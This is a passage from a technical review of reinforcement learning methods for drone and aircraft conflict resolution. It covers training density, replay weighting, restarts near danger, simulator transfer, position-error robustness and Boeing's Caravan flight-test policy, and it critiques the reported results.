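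Each drone entering the central part of the disc has a 5% chance of receiving an order to move to the other set of layers. Only these climbing and descending drones take avoiding action. The others fly straight at 10 metres per second, so any difference in safety comes from the manoeuvring drones' decisions. The simulator adds drones at the edge of the disc at a steady rate and spreads them evenly.

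The first experiment used six traffic densities, from 25 to 300 aircraft per square NM. The disc held between 206 and 2,473 drones at a time, of which 10 to 124 were changing altitude. Neighbouring drones in a layer were roughly 1.5 km apart at the lowest density and about 430 metres apart at the highest, both far more than the 50-metre minimum.

The agent observes four numbers about its own drone and nine about each of three intruders. A hand-written rule picks the intruders from the drones within 556 metres whose altitude lies between the agent's current and target altitudes. It selects those already in loss of separation first, then those in conflict, then the rest by their time to the closest point of approach. At each step, the agent can turn by up to 45 degrees and sets a horizontal speed of 5 to 15 metres per second and a vertical speed of 0 to 5 metres per second. Vertical movement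 is always towards the target layer, so even random actions eventually get the drone there.

The reward at each step contains a single term:

r = −0.25 × N

N is the number of drones with which the ownship is in loss of separation. The agent gets no reward for arriving and no penalty for a detour. Groot and colleagues kept the reward this simple to avoid building their own preferences into the policy, but as a result, nearly every step in quiet traffic has a reward of zero.

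For comparison, the researchers used a geometric method based on the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), which they call the shortest way out because it makes the smallest sufficient change of velocity. If a drone is due to pass 20 metres from another in 15 seconds and needs 30 metres more clearance, it changes its sideways velocity by 2 metres per second. With only 5 seconds left, the change would have to be 6 metres per second. The method can also change the drone's vertical speed, which is otherwise a steady 2.5 metres per second when climbing or descending. The drone keeps any changed course until it has passed its closest point to the other drone or a new conflict appears.

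### The learned policy against the formula

Groot and colleagues trained a separate policy for each traffic density and tested it at that density. Training levelled off after about 20,000 manoeuvres in the three runs whose progress they show. The table gives losses of separation per 1,000 altitude changes.

| Density (aircraft per square NM) | Shortest way out | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
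| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +87.5% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17.3% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

Both methods were safer than flying straight to the target layer. Groot and colleagues conclude that learning copes better than the formula as traffic gets denser, and the results at the two ends of the table support this. The results in the middle fit less well, with the learned policy ahead at density 100, about level at 150 and behind again at 200. They report no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies, so chance may explain the poor result at 200, the good one at 300, or both. Even at 300, the learned policy lost separation about once in every 41 manoeuvres.

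The figures at density 25 also allow a rough estimate of how rare the penalty was. Crossing eight layers at 2.5 metres per second takes about 49 seconds, or 33 steps, assuming steps of 1.5 seconds as in a companion study of the same problem. Aircraft under the trained policy therefore lost separation about once every 6,600 steps. If each loss lasted three or four steps, about one step in 2,000 was penalised. Critical states are more common, since many end safely, but an agent that gets no penalty has little sign that it was in danger.

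The table also puts the learned policy at a slight disadvantage, because it counts separate losses of separation while the reward counts every step spent in one. Replacing one long loss with two brief ones could therefore improve the policy's return but worsen its result in the table. Groot and colleagues found that the learned policies did better relative to the formula when measured by return.

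This experiment cannot show what caused the trend, because the training and test densities changed together. The learned policy may have gained on the formula at density 300 because its replay buffer contained more losses of separation to learn from, or the formula may work badly in crowded airspace.

### Secondary conflicts

A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another, known as a secondary conflict. In dense traffic, resolving that one may create a third, and so on. In the first experiment, drones using either method met more conflicts than drones that took no avoiding action, and those using the learned policy met more than those using the formula. Groot and colleagues think this difference arises because the formula always gives the smallest change that resolves the conflict, which exposes the drone to less of the surrounding traffic. The learned policy has no direct incentive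 to keep its manoeuvres small.

In the companion study, *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues looked more closely at what such policies do. They trained four policies with different controls: vertical speed alone, vertical and horizontal speed, horizontal speed and heading, and all three. The traffic density was 188 aircraft per square NM, or 55 per square km (the paper swaps these units). They then plotted each policy's average action against the time and distance of the closest point of approach.

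The policies that could change horizontal motion did so even when the predicted distance was more than 50 metres and there was no conflict yet, a situation in which MVP does nothing. Two of the learned policies, the one controlling both speeds and the one controlling horizontal speed and heading, had fewer secondary conflicts than MVP did with the same controls.

The policy for horizontal speed and heading also lost separation less often than MVP, even though 0.33% of its conflicts ended in a loss, compared with 0.15% for MVP. It must therefore have met fewer than half as many conflicts, so it was much better than MVP at avoiding conflicts but worse at resolving them. One would expect this from an agent with too few critical states to learn from, because ordinary traffic gives it plenty of practice at keeping well clear of other aircraft and little at getting out of dangerous situations.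 The companion study did not test this explanation.

More controls did not make a policy safer. The policy with all three did worse than the best of the others, even though it could have copied any of them. It changed altitude slowly, which reduced losses per minute but left the aircraft more time to encounter traffic during each manoeuvre. The researchers suspect that the policy needed longer training or had settled in a local optimum, where no small change improves a policy even though better ones exist. The 2024 agents also had all three controls, which may partly explain their many secondary conflicts.

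### Training at 25, 300 and 2,000

The second experiment varies training density and test density independently. Groot and colleagues trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 aircraft per square NM and tested each at all six densities from the first experiment. A density of 2,000, which nobody expects over a real city, would put about 16,500 drones in the disc, with neighbours in a layer roughly 170 metres apart.

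The policy trained at density 25 did badly in denser traffic. It had learned to climb or descend slowly and wait for gaps, which works when the layers are nearly empty. As the layers filled up, it took longer to reach its target and lost separation more often. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 flew more slowly horizontally, and Groot and colleagues describe them as possibly more cautious. They also met fewer conflicts, although the reward contains no penalty for a conflict. In crowded airspace a conflict is more likely to end in a loss of separation, so an agent can learn to avoid conflicts from the penalty for losses alone.

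Up to a test density of 150, the policies trained at 300 and 2,000 lost separation about equally often. Above that, the one trained at 2,000 was safer. It also did better than the policies trained at the test density itself, and better than the formula at all but the lowest densities.

At densities of 25 and 50, the advantage over the formula was gone and the two were roughly level. For the policy trained at 2,000, losses were also more severe at these two densities than in denser traffic, the reverse of the usual trend. Groot and colleagues measure severity from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a collision). They suggest that there may be a minimum density below which a policy trained at high density should not operate, but they leave the cause open.

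### Should training be harder than operation?

Based on these results, Groot and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, training on scenarios much more complex than those expected in operation, even if they are unrealistic. They reason that dense traffic makes the penalty less rare and produces a greater variety of dangerous situations.

Denser traffic can increase the variety of conflicts much faster than their frequency. Suppose a climbing drone at density 25 is in conflict with an average of 0.01 other drones at any moment. At density 2,000, the average would be 0.8. If conflicts arise independently, the chance of at least one rises from 1% to 55%, while the chance of two or more at once rises almost 4,000-fold, from about one in 20,000 to 19%. This fits the second experiment, where the policy trained at 2,000 had an advantage only at test densities where a drone is more likely to face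 several conflicts at once.

But denser traffic also changes the problem the agent learns to solve. These agents observe only three intruders, so two situations can look identical to them even when the amount of other traffic nearby differs. A turn away from those three intruders probably leads towards other aircraft at density 2,000, but into empty airspace at density 25. A policy trained in dense traffic may therefore learn a caution that is useless in sparse traffic.

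The choice of intruders is another possible cause of the reversal. Halfway through an eight-layer climb at density 25, the region from which the rule picks its three intruders contains fewer than two drones on average, so at least one of the three places is usually empty. At density 2,000, the region would contain about 140. A policy trained at that density would almost never have an empty place until the drone was close to its target, so in thin traffic it would have to act on observations that were rare in its training. One fairly easy test would be to add a share of low-density episodes to the training.

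Useful training density must also have an upper limit. At 20,000 drones per square NM, neighbours in a layer would be about 50 metres apart, the same as the separation minimum. Hardly any action would then avoid a loss of separation, so the penalties would no longer distinguish good manoeuvres from bad ones. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) build up to difficult traffic more safely by starting with sparse traffic and mild penalties, then raising both. They report that this curriculum shortened training by about 14% and cut near mid-air collisions in peak traffic by about 59%. However, their abstract credits the 59% reduction, measured against the next-best method, to the whole system, which also has a new type of policy network. The curriculum's own contribution is therefore uncertain.

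The Delft traffic was also unusually simple. Real drone traffic would probably bunch around warehouses and landing sites, so one flight could pass through both crowded and empty airspace, and nearby aircraft would react to it. Groot and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe their task as mostly single-agent, since the only interaction was between the few drones changing altitude. If every aircraft is learning, crowding may make training less stable.

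Work on air taxis gives some reason to expect this. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, studied a learned policy of the D2MAV-A type. They describe instability and convergence problems when aircraft merge close together, and warn that such a policy may give wrong advice in denser traffic than it was trained on. This warning agrees with the Delft result for the policy trained at 25.

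Chen and colleagues adjust the traffic to suit the policy. A planning program divides time at each crossing or merging point into 200-second windows and limits the number of aircraft in each, for instance to three. If a window is full, the next flight waits on the ground. Chen and colleagues report that with this planning the learned policy could meet safety targets that it could not meet otherwise. The drawback is delay before departure. The planning program and the policy also interfere with each other, because an aircraft that changes speed to avoid a conflict may arrive outside its planned window.

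### Replaying the same danger more often

Replay weighting changes how often the agent reuses a stored step, without changing the traffic. In its best-known form, prioritised replay, the agent draws each step with a probability proportional to its error on that step. If critical steps are 0.01% of the buffer and have 100 times the priority of the others, they make up about 1% of the draws, and the share of batches that contain no critical steps falls from 97% to 8%.

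However, the agent sees no new encounters. At that share, a buffer of one million steps holds only 100 critical steps, perhaps from 20 or 30 encounters. Each would come up about 25,000 times in a million updates. The agent may nearly memorize these few encounters and still fail in a different geometry.

Weighting can also distort the agent's estimate of risk if it favours bad outcomes over good ones. Take a manoeuvre that leads to a loss of separation once in 100 attempts. If the agent replays the failures ten times as often as the successes, failures make up 10 of every 109 samples, so a risk of 1% looks like 9%. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution to the update by an importance weight:

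w = d_operation / d_training

Here d_operation is the probability of the sample in operation, and d_training is its probability in the training samples. In the example, a failure gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ (10/109), or about 0.11, and a success gets about 1.09. The weighted average is again 1%. The true operational probabilities are usually unknown during training, so the unweighted buffer has to serve as an estimate of them.

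Unequal weights make an average noisier. As a rule of thumb, n weighted samples are as informative as n divided by the average of w² unweighted samples, where the average is taken over the training samples. In the example that average is 1.08, so the correction loses only about 7% of the samples. The loss is far larger when something common in operation is rare in training. If quiet flight makes up 90% of operation but only 1% of the training samples, each quiet sample gets a weight of 90. The average of w² is then about 81, and 10,000 samples are only as informative as about 120 unweighted ones. If a situation never appears in training, its d_training is zero and no weight can correct for its absence.

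A full correction also returns critical states to their original small share of the average error. The agent draws these states more often, so its estimates of them are steadier, but training puts no extra emphasis on getting them right. A designer who wants that emphasis must apply only part of the correction and accept some bias. Testing aims for an unbiased failure rate, so the full correction is the right choice there, and studies of ACAS X use weighted encounters in this way.

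Correcting for denser traffic is much harder, since density affects what happens after every step. The designer would need to know how much more likely what happened at each step was in the dense simulator than in real traffic, then multiply these ratios over the whole encounter. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 30 steps gives a weight of 237, so a few encounters would dominate the average.

### Restarting near danger

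With restarts, the simulator saves a dangerous situation and later begins a new episode, or simulated flight, from it. The agent can then take a different action and observe a new result, which replaying an old step does not allow. The traffic behaves as it did before. Boeing's engineers used a related idea when they biased their simulator's starting positions towards conflicts.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, a method for choosing which situations to attempt again. It alternates between training and evaluation. During training, it saves states that are unfamiliar or where the agent's value estimates poorly matched what happened next. During evaluation, it runs the current policy many times from each saved state, measures the results, and estimates the regret, which is the gap between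 the current result and the best result so far from similar states.

One version of the method starts more episodes from high-regret states. The other divides its starts between the original and saved states, and gives steps from high-regret episodes a higher replay priority. Both still start some episodes from the original states so that the agent does not forget how to handle ordinary conditions.

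In one test, a simulated car had to cross a map and reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The table gives the trained agents' probability of success.

| Method | Where episodes start | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm | The original start | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | Rarely visited states | 0.65 |
| RARE | Saved states, with training focused on high regret | 0.74 |

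Using regret instead of failures alone matters because some failures can't be avoided. If two aircraft are so close that no manoeuvre can keep them apart, more practice won't help the agent. Gros and colleagues built a map with a region where even the best policy often fails. Their method spent too much of its training there until they added the regret estimate, which shifted training elsewhere once there was little left to gain.

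RARE did not help everywhere. On the easiest of three maps, most methods performed about equally well. In a second type of task, a grid with moving obstacles and a door, deep Q-learning never found the goal, with or without prioritised replay. Replay weighting can only change how often the agent learns from experiences already in the buffer, so it cannot help the agent learn from successes it has never had. Gros and colleagues calculated their averages only from training runs in which the agent reached the goal at least once, which overstates the performance of any method that often fails completely. All the tasks were grid worlds, far simpler than air traffic.

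Restarts have also helped a walking robot. In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a four-legged robot to cross cluttered rooms. They note that a collision normally ends the episode, so the robot spends very little time in the states just before one. After many of the simulated collisions, their program returns the robot to the position and speed it had about two seconds earlier. It also applies a penalty so that the robot cannot benefit from repeated crashes.

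In the hardest simulated rooms, the robot reached its goal in 90% of trials with restarts and 83% without, and it collided in 5% and 8% of trials respectively. Each figure comes from 300 trials, so the difference in collisions is only about nine events and could be chance. The gain in success rate is clearer. In the easiest rooms, both versions succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues argue that longer training without restarts would not close the gap, because it would mostly add steps in open space, but they did not test this.

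An earlier attempt was less successful. The agent in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. Its developers saved the starting state of each episode that ended badly and started some later episodes from these states. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. The saved states came from the beginning of an episode, possibly long before the decision that caused the crash. Average reward is also a poor measure of safety, because slower progress can offset the gain from fewer crashes.

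For aircraft, the right time to restart would depend on speed and geometry. A restart a few seconds before a loss of separation may leave no way to avoid it, while one several minutes earlier may produce an ordinary flight in which the conflict never develops. RARE's regret estimate could help find the useful interval, but it would require many extra simulations for each saved state.

Restarts seem most promising in thin traffic. At density 25, the policy trained at that density lost separation almost twice as often as the formula, and the policy trained at 2,000 only roughly matched the formula. Restarting from conflicts at density 25 would give the agent more critical states without training it for dense traffic. But it would produce few encounters with several aircraft at once, so it could not replace dense training for a policy that has to work in both thin and dense traffic. Groot and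 colleagues did not try restarts, and neither RARE nor SEA-Nav involved air traffic, so the two approaches have yet to be compared.

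## Changing the simulator and adding position error: two experiments from 2025

In the Delft density experiments, the agent had a simple flight model, exact positions and neighbours that mostly flew straight. A policy that relies on such conditions may do worse without them, a difference researchers call the simulation gap. Two experiments presented at the same conference in December 2025 each studied part of this gap. One moved agents from a simple simulator to a more detailed one, and the other added errors to the positions the agents observed.

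### Where training and operation differ

The gap has four main parts: aircraft dynamics, sensor error and delay, the behaviour of other pilots, and the mix of encounters. A simulated aircraft may take up a new heading at once, while a real one has to bank and turn. Boeing's engineers therefore trained the policy in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) on a deliberately conservative approximation of the real task. Sensors and radio links may give wrong or outdated positions. Other pilots may turn or climb when the agent predicts that they will fly straight. Real traffic may also contain encounters that were rare in training, and Aziz and Wei's policy met such encounters on unfamiliar routes.

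Researchers often make one part of a simulation more realistic while simplifying another. An earlier Delft study by Badea, Groot and colleagues, *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a SAC policy with position errors of up to 500 metres, delays of up to 3 seconds before an action took effect, and winds of up to 30 metres per second. They report that the policy kept aircraft safely apart under these conditions. But the simulated airliners changed heading, speed and altitude instantly, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would handle an aircraft that needs 20 seconds to complete a turn. Badea and colleagues simplified the dynamics to find the most that RL could achieve, and they recommend repeating the work with realistic dynamics.

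The two 2025 experiments are narrower. A lightweight simulator usually saves computation by simplifying how aircraft move, so changing the simulator probably affects mainly the dynamics. The position-error experiment concerns sensors. Neither experiment puts a human pilot in the other aircraft or uses encounters from recorded traffic.

### Learning in a simple simulator first

Detailed simulation takes more computing time, and an old remedy is to do part of the learning in a simpler, faster simulator. Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, reported that using simulators of different fidelity could reduce the number of real-world samples an agent needs.

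In *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025) applied the idea to air traffic, partly to reduce the climate impact of training. Their agents trained first in a simple simulator, then in a detailed one. Training always totaled three million steps, so each step in the simple simulator replaced one in the detailed simulator. For comparison, other agents trained for all three million steps in the detailed simulator.

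The researchers tried five algorithms. SAC, DDPG and TD3 are off-policy, meaning they reuse old steps from a replay buffer, while PPO and A2C are on-policy and learn only from new steps.

Training SAC for 60% of its steps in the simple simulator raised its reward in the detailed simulator by 24% and cut training time by 20%, compared with training only in the detailed simulator. For DDPG, a 40% share of simple training raised reward by 37% and cut training time by 16%. The on-policy algorithms barely improved or did worse.

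The time savings are small relative to the number of steps replaced. If training time is proportional to the number of steps in each simulator, the figures imply that a step in the simple simulator took about two-thirds as long as one in the detailed simulator for SAC, and 60% as long for DDPG. Part of each step is spent updating the neural networks, which takes the same time in either simulator, so much of the training time would remain even if the simulator were instantaneous.

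The higher reward is more surprising, because SAC had only 1.2 million detailed steps instead of three million. Perhaps the simple simulator let the agent learn the basic geometry of avoidance before it dealt with the complications. Li and colleagues' curriculum of gradually denser traffic suggests that starting with an easier task can help even when computing time is not limited. The reported splits may also have been the best of several, in which case luck may have added to the gains.

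### The replay buffer as a bridge

Moec and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer may soften the change of simulator. If the buffer holds the latest million steps and the agent keeps it when it switches, every stored step comes from the simple simulator at first. The proportion of simple-simulator steps falls to 75% after 250,000 steps in the detailed simulator, and to zero after a million. The agent therefore adapts to the detailed simulator gradually, while still training on steps from the simple one. PPO's first batch after the switch comes entirely from the detailed simulator, and a few updates on such batches could undo useful behaviour.

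Reusing old steps can also carry over errors from the simple simulator. If an aircraft turns instantly in that simulator but takes several seconds in the detailed one, the critic learns from the old steps that a late turn works. The agent keeps learning this error until new steps overwrite the old ones. The buffer helps overall only if enough of what matters, such as which side to pass on, is the same in both simulators.

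The on-policy algorithms may also have failed to benefit because they learn slowly, as PPO seemed to do in the BlueSky-Gym trials. A slow learner that spends half its training in the wrong simulator has too little left for the right one. Emptying SAC's replay buffer at the switch between simulators would help separate the explanations. If most of the 24% gain disappeared, the buffer would be the likely cause.

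On-policy learning can use cheap simulation in another way. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* mixes data from both simulators in each update instead of switching between them. In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, each update follows an estimate of the direction in which the policy should change. A control variate corrects that estimate using a related quantity that is cheaper to measure:

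corrected estimate = D + c(M − P)

D is the average from a few detailed runs, P the average from simple runs paired with them, and M the average from many more simple runs. The constant c sets how strong the correction is. If D is 5, P is 4 and M is 3, the paired simple runs came out 1 too high, so the detailed runs were probably too high as well. With c = 1, the corrected estimate is 4. Errors in the simple simulator don't bias the result, because they affect M and P equally on average. Its results only have to correlate with those of the detailed simulator. So the poor on-policy results in the Delft experiment may come from the abrupt switch, and don't necessarily mean that PPO can't learn from a simple simulator.

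### A higher reward is not a safety count

Most rewards combine safety with efficiency, so a 24% gain in reward does not mean 24% fewer losses of separation. In Badea and colleagues' study, for example, each loss of separation reduces the reward by 10 points, and an aircraft flying straight towards its destination receives 0.1 points more per step than one flying 29 degrees off course. A hundred steps of straighter flight therefore offset one loss of separation.

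The percentage also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. A rise from 50 to 62 is 24%, but if every flight received a fixed bonus of 100, the same improvement would be a rise from 150 to 162, or 8%. Moec and colleagues' figures are good evidence that one training schedule worked better than another on the same task, but they can't be compared with the losses of separation in the density experiment.

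The detailed environment is also a simulator, so the experiment measures transfer from one model to another. A real aircraft can differ from both in ways nobody thought to model. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, trained a controller in simulation, with random winds and sensor noise, to hold a drone on course. In five real flights, the drone strayed about twice as far from its path as in simulated copies of those flights. They attribute the clearest mismatch, in the drone's orientation, to an autopilot setting that better simulated aerodynamics would not have revealed. The setting turned the real drone's nose towards the next waypoint, which the simulated drone never did.

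### Training with and without position noise

Position error matters much more for drones than for airliners. The largest error Badea and colleagues added, 500 metres, is about 5% of the 5 NM separation minimum for airliners. A 30-metre error is 60% of the 50-metre minimum common in drone research.

Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*, measured how such errors affect geometric methods. U-space is the European Union's system for managing drone traffic. The researchers simulated 720,000 encounters between pairs of drones for each method, varying the angle between the drones and the intruder's speed. The stated position accuracy was 30 metres and the separation minimum was 50 metres. MVP prevented 98.5% of the losses of separation. The remaining losses were mostly shallow, with an average closest distance of 44 metres.

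MVP did slightly better than two versions of the velocity obstacle, another geometric method, which works out all the velocities that would lead to a conflict and picks a different one. Rahman and colleagues think one reason is that MVP makes larger speed changes. A larger change leaves a little extra distance between the aircraft, so a small position error is less likely to bring them too close.

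The follow-up experiment added reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained two policies to choose a drone's speed and heading, one with exact positions and the other with random position errors drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The researchers then compared both policies with MVP.

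The two policies had similar numbers of losses of separation, and both consistently had fewer than MVP. Both also tended to resolve conflicts by changing speed alone. Vlaskin and colleagues conclude that the learned policies cope better with noise.

That conclusion also requires comparing each method's results with and without noise. Suppose noise raises MVP's losses of separation from 10 to 15 and a learned policy's from 5 to 10. The learned policy has fewer losses, but noise has added five to each, so it is safer but no more robust. An engineer could also make MVP more cautious by having it aim for 70 metres instead of 50. Even Delft's own work does not settle which method is safer. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra found that their learned method prevented fewer losses of separation than MVP.

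### Why noisy training changed so little

Gaussian errors with an average of zero partly cancel out. If each position report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the error in the average of 15 reports has a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. The drone's path averages out errors in a similar way, although the policy does not compute an average. An error to the left makes the drone respond a little too much in one second, an error to the right makes it respond too little in the next, and its path depends on the sum of these responses. A policy trained on exact positions may therefore cope without having learned to handle errors.

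The preference for speed changes may help too. When Rahman and colleagues simulated two drones on courses only 5 degrees apart, position error barely affected the forward part of MVP's chosen velocity, which varied by about 0.5 knots. The sideways part averaged almost zero but varied by 2.1 knots, so the same encounter could send the drone left or right depending on the error. A drone that stays on course and slows down avoids this problem, although at a crossing it still has to estimate which drone will arrive first.

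Training with position errors can also make a policy keep larger margins, but a policy trained on exact positions may already keep them. The Delft policies in the vertical-manoeuvre study often acted before any conflict existed. If a drone usually passes 100 metres from its neighbours, a position error of 10 or 20 metres rarely causes a loss of separation.

The result is also weak evidence about noisy training in general. With only one policy trained each way, ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a small benefit. Any benefit would also appear mainly in critical states, which are rare in both kinds of training.

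### Errors that do not average out

Real surveillance errors are harder to handle than Gaussian noise drawn afresh for each report, because they can include a bias that shifts the position in the same direction throughout an encounter, for example when satellite signals bounce off a building. If a drone plans to pass an intruder at 60 metres but a bias makes the intruder seem 20 metres farther away than it is, the true distance will be 40 metres, however many reports the drone receives. A bias that both drones share doesn't affect their relative position, but drones in different streets won't usually share one.

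*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (Joshi, Kapur and Kandath, 2023) tested a drone policy under both kinds of error. Filters that smooth successive measurements improved its performance when the noise was unbiased. Smoothing can't remove a constant offset, because the offset is the same in every measurement. Surprisingly, adding more noise during testing sometimes helped, possibly because random variation can help a policy escape a bad response to a biased position.

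Delay also makes the reported position consistently lag behind the aircraft. An intruder flying at 10 metres per second is 20 metres ahead of a position report that is two seconds old. Lost messages have the same effect. European drones broadcast their position once a second, so after five missing reports in a row, the last known position is 50 metres behind the intruder, a distance equal to the separation minimum. If each report has an independent 10% chance of being lost, all five are lost in only one of every 100,000 sequences of five, but a building that blocks the signal can block all five.

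Errors that drift slowly are a further problem because they look like real movement, whereas independent errors make an intruder appear to jump about, which a filter can detect as false. Rahman and colleagues built lost messages into their simulator's surveillance model but left them out of the experiment to isolate the effect of position error. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) similarly varied either position or velocity while keeping the other exact. Testing errors separately is a sensible way to find causes, but in flight they occur together.

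Training matters more when the errors are chosen to do harm. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) considered drones that adjust their speed on crossing and merging routes. Each drone relies on its own GPS position and those of its neighbours. Signal reflections in cities cause errors of 10 to 60 metres, and an attacker can send false signals (spoofing). Either can corrupt the agent's whole observation at once.

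In training, each observation has a probability R of being replaced by a nearly worst-case one:

false observation = S − κ × sign(∇V)

S is the list of true values, and κ is the largest plausible error in each. V is the critic's estimate of the return, and ∇V measures how V changes with each value in S. The formula shifts every value by its full error in whichever direction lowers V. If V falls by 0.01 for each metre that an intruder comes closer, and the error limit is 30 metres, the false position lowers V by about 0.3. The formula treats V as a straight line near the true state, so it becomes less reliable as the permitted errors grow. It is fast because the trainer does not have to search for the worst error at every step.

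The resulting policy had almost no collisions with up to 35% of observations corrupted, and did better than one trained without the attacks. This is consistent with the Delft result. Gaussian errors are as likely to help as to harm, while errors from the attacks always push towards a worse situation, so an agent has more to learn from them.

Even this model leaves out errors that persist over time. It corrupts each step independently, so at R = 0.35 the chance that ten particular steps in a row are all corrupted is about one in 36,000. A drone flying past a tall building, or within range of a spoofer, could easily receive ten bad positions in a row. Counting collisions is also a more lenient measure than counting losses of separation.

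### Pilots who fly by eye

Under visual flight rules (VFR), pilots avoid other traffic by looking out of the window, and they may change course without telling anyone. Their turns can matter far more than sensor errors. Rahman and colleagues' drones looked for conflicts 15 seconds ahead. In that time, a light aircraft flying at 90 knots and turning at the standard rate of 3 degrees per second will move about 260 metres to one side of its predicted straight path.

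*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trained a drone with PPO among crewed aircraft that move partly at random. The simulator models the drone's flight in detail, including its orientation, but treats the crewed aircraft as points moving at realistic speeds. The agent observes distances, headings, risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres. Its reward heavily penalises losses of separation and time spent in a risk zone. The trained drone avoided collisions and responded to sudden intrusions without reprogramming.

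This is encouraging for a drone facing unpredictable movement, but random movement is only a partial model of a pilot. A pilot who sees the drone may turn away from it, possibly towards the side the drone has just chosen, while one who hasn't seen it will carry on. The drone's best action can depend on whether the pilot has seen it, and the drone may not be able to tell until the pilot starts to turn. A model could include such reactions, but someone would have to measure how often pilots notice small drones and what they do next.

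Aircraft that follow different rules can disrupt a policy even when there are no human pilots. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used language models to control drones in BlueSky. Training on examples labelled by people reduced near mid-air collisions among these drones and with drones that followed fixed rules. A second method, which trained the model on preferences between its answers, helped in some cooperative settings but was less robust in mixed traffic. Sharifi and colleagues' learned fleets, by contrast, did well alongside aircraft that followed fixed rules, perhaps because they had trained with them.

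In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues tested a policy under both kinds of uncertainty combined, with noisy positions, lost communications, faulty sensors and crewed aircraft that do not cooperate. Such combinations matter because one problem can hide another. If five position reports go missing just as a pilot begins the turn described above, a straight-line estimate of the aircraft's position will be off by only about 30 metres when contact returns. But by then the aircraft will have turned 15 degrees, and the drone will have lost five seconds of its time to respond.

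## Boeing's flight test of a simulator-trained avoidance policy

The Delft policies ran only in simulation, but Boeing flew a learned avoidance policy on a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan, with a second aircraft as the intruder. Denis Osipychev and Dragos Margineantu of Boeing and Girish Chowdhary of the University of Illinois describe the system in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. They designed it for uncontrolled airspace, where neither a controller nor a fixed procedure keeps aircraft apart horizontally. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work.

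### One intruder in a square of airspace

The training task has two aircraft in a flat area of 20 by 20 km. The agent must stay at least 1,000 metres from the intruder and rejoin its original route within 300 seconds. It can turn and change speed, but not altitude. It observes eight numbers: the heading and speed of each aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to its own goal. The intruder never changes its plans or reacts to the agent, and the agent always has exact information about it. Osipychev and colleagues call these strong assumptions and suggest later research could relax them.

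The reward depends only on how the encounter turns out:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Loss of separation | −100 |
| Separation kept, but no return to the route | −10 |
| Separation kept and route rejoined | +100 |

These values strongly reward the agent for getting back on its route. Suppose it could either stay clear for certain by abandoning the route, or try to rejoin it with a probability q of losing separation. Ignoring the discount factor, trying to rejoin has an expected reward of 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. This is higher than the −10 for abandoning the route whenever q is below 0.55, so a reward-maximising agent would accept even a 50% risk of losing separation. Real choices will seldom be this stark. If staying clear without rejoining the route earned +90 instead of −10, the agent would accept a risk of only 5%.

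The designers make conflicts common by starting both aircraft on a circle, pointed at its centre, so that their paths always cross. If their speeds are equal, they reach the centre together. On a circle of 5 km radius, two aircraft flying at right angles at 70 and 80 metres per second would pass about 470 metres apart, which is a conflict. At 50 and 100 metres per second they would pass more than 2 km apart, so not every start produces a conflict.

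The agent trained with PPO for 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flight, split into roughly a million episodes.

Starting aircraft on a circle gives the agent little useful practice with aircraft that fly almost side by side and slowly converge. Even on a circle of 10 km radius, the largest that fits in the area, two aircraft whose courses differ by less than about 6 degrees start less than 1,000 metres apart, so they have lost separation before the agent can act.

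### Tighter limits than the aircraft has

The training simulator treats an aircraft as a point without mass that can turn and accelerate within fixed limits. Boeing set most of these limits tighter than the Caravan's own:

| Quantity | Training simulator | Caravan |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (m/s) | 50 to 100 | 31 to 100 |
| Acceleration along the flight path (m/s²) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.5 |
| Turn rate (degrees per second) | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |

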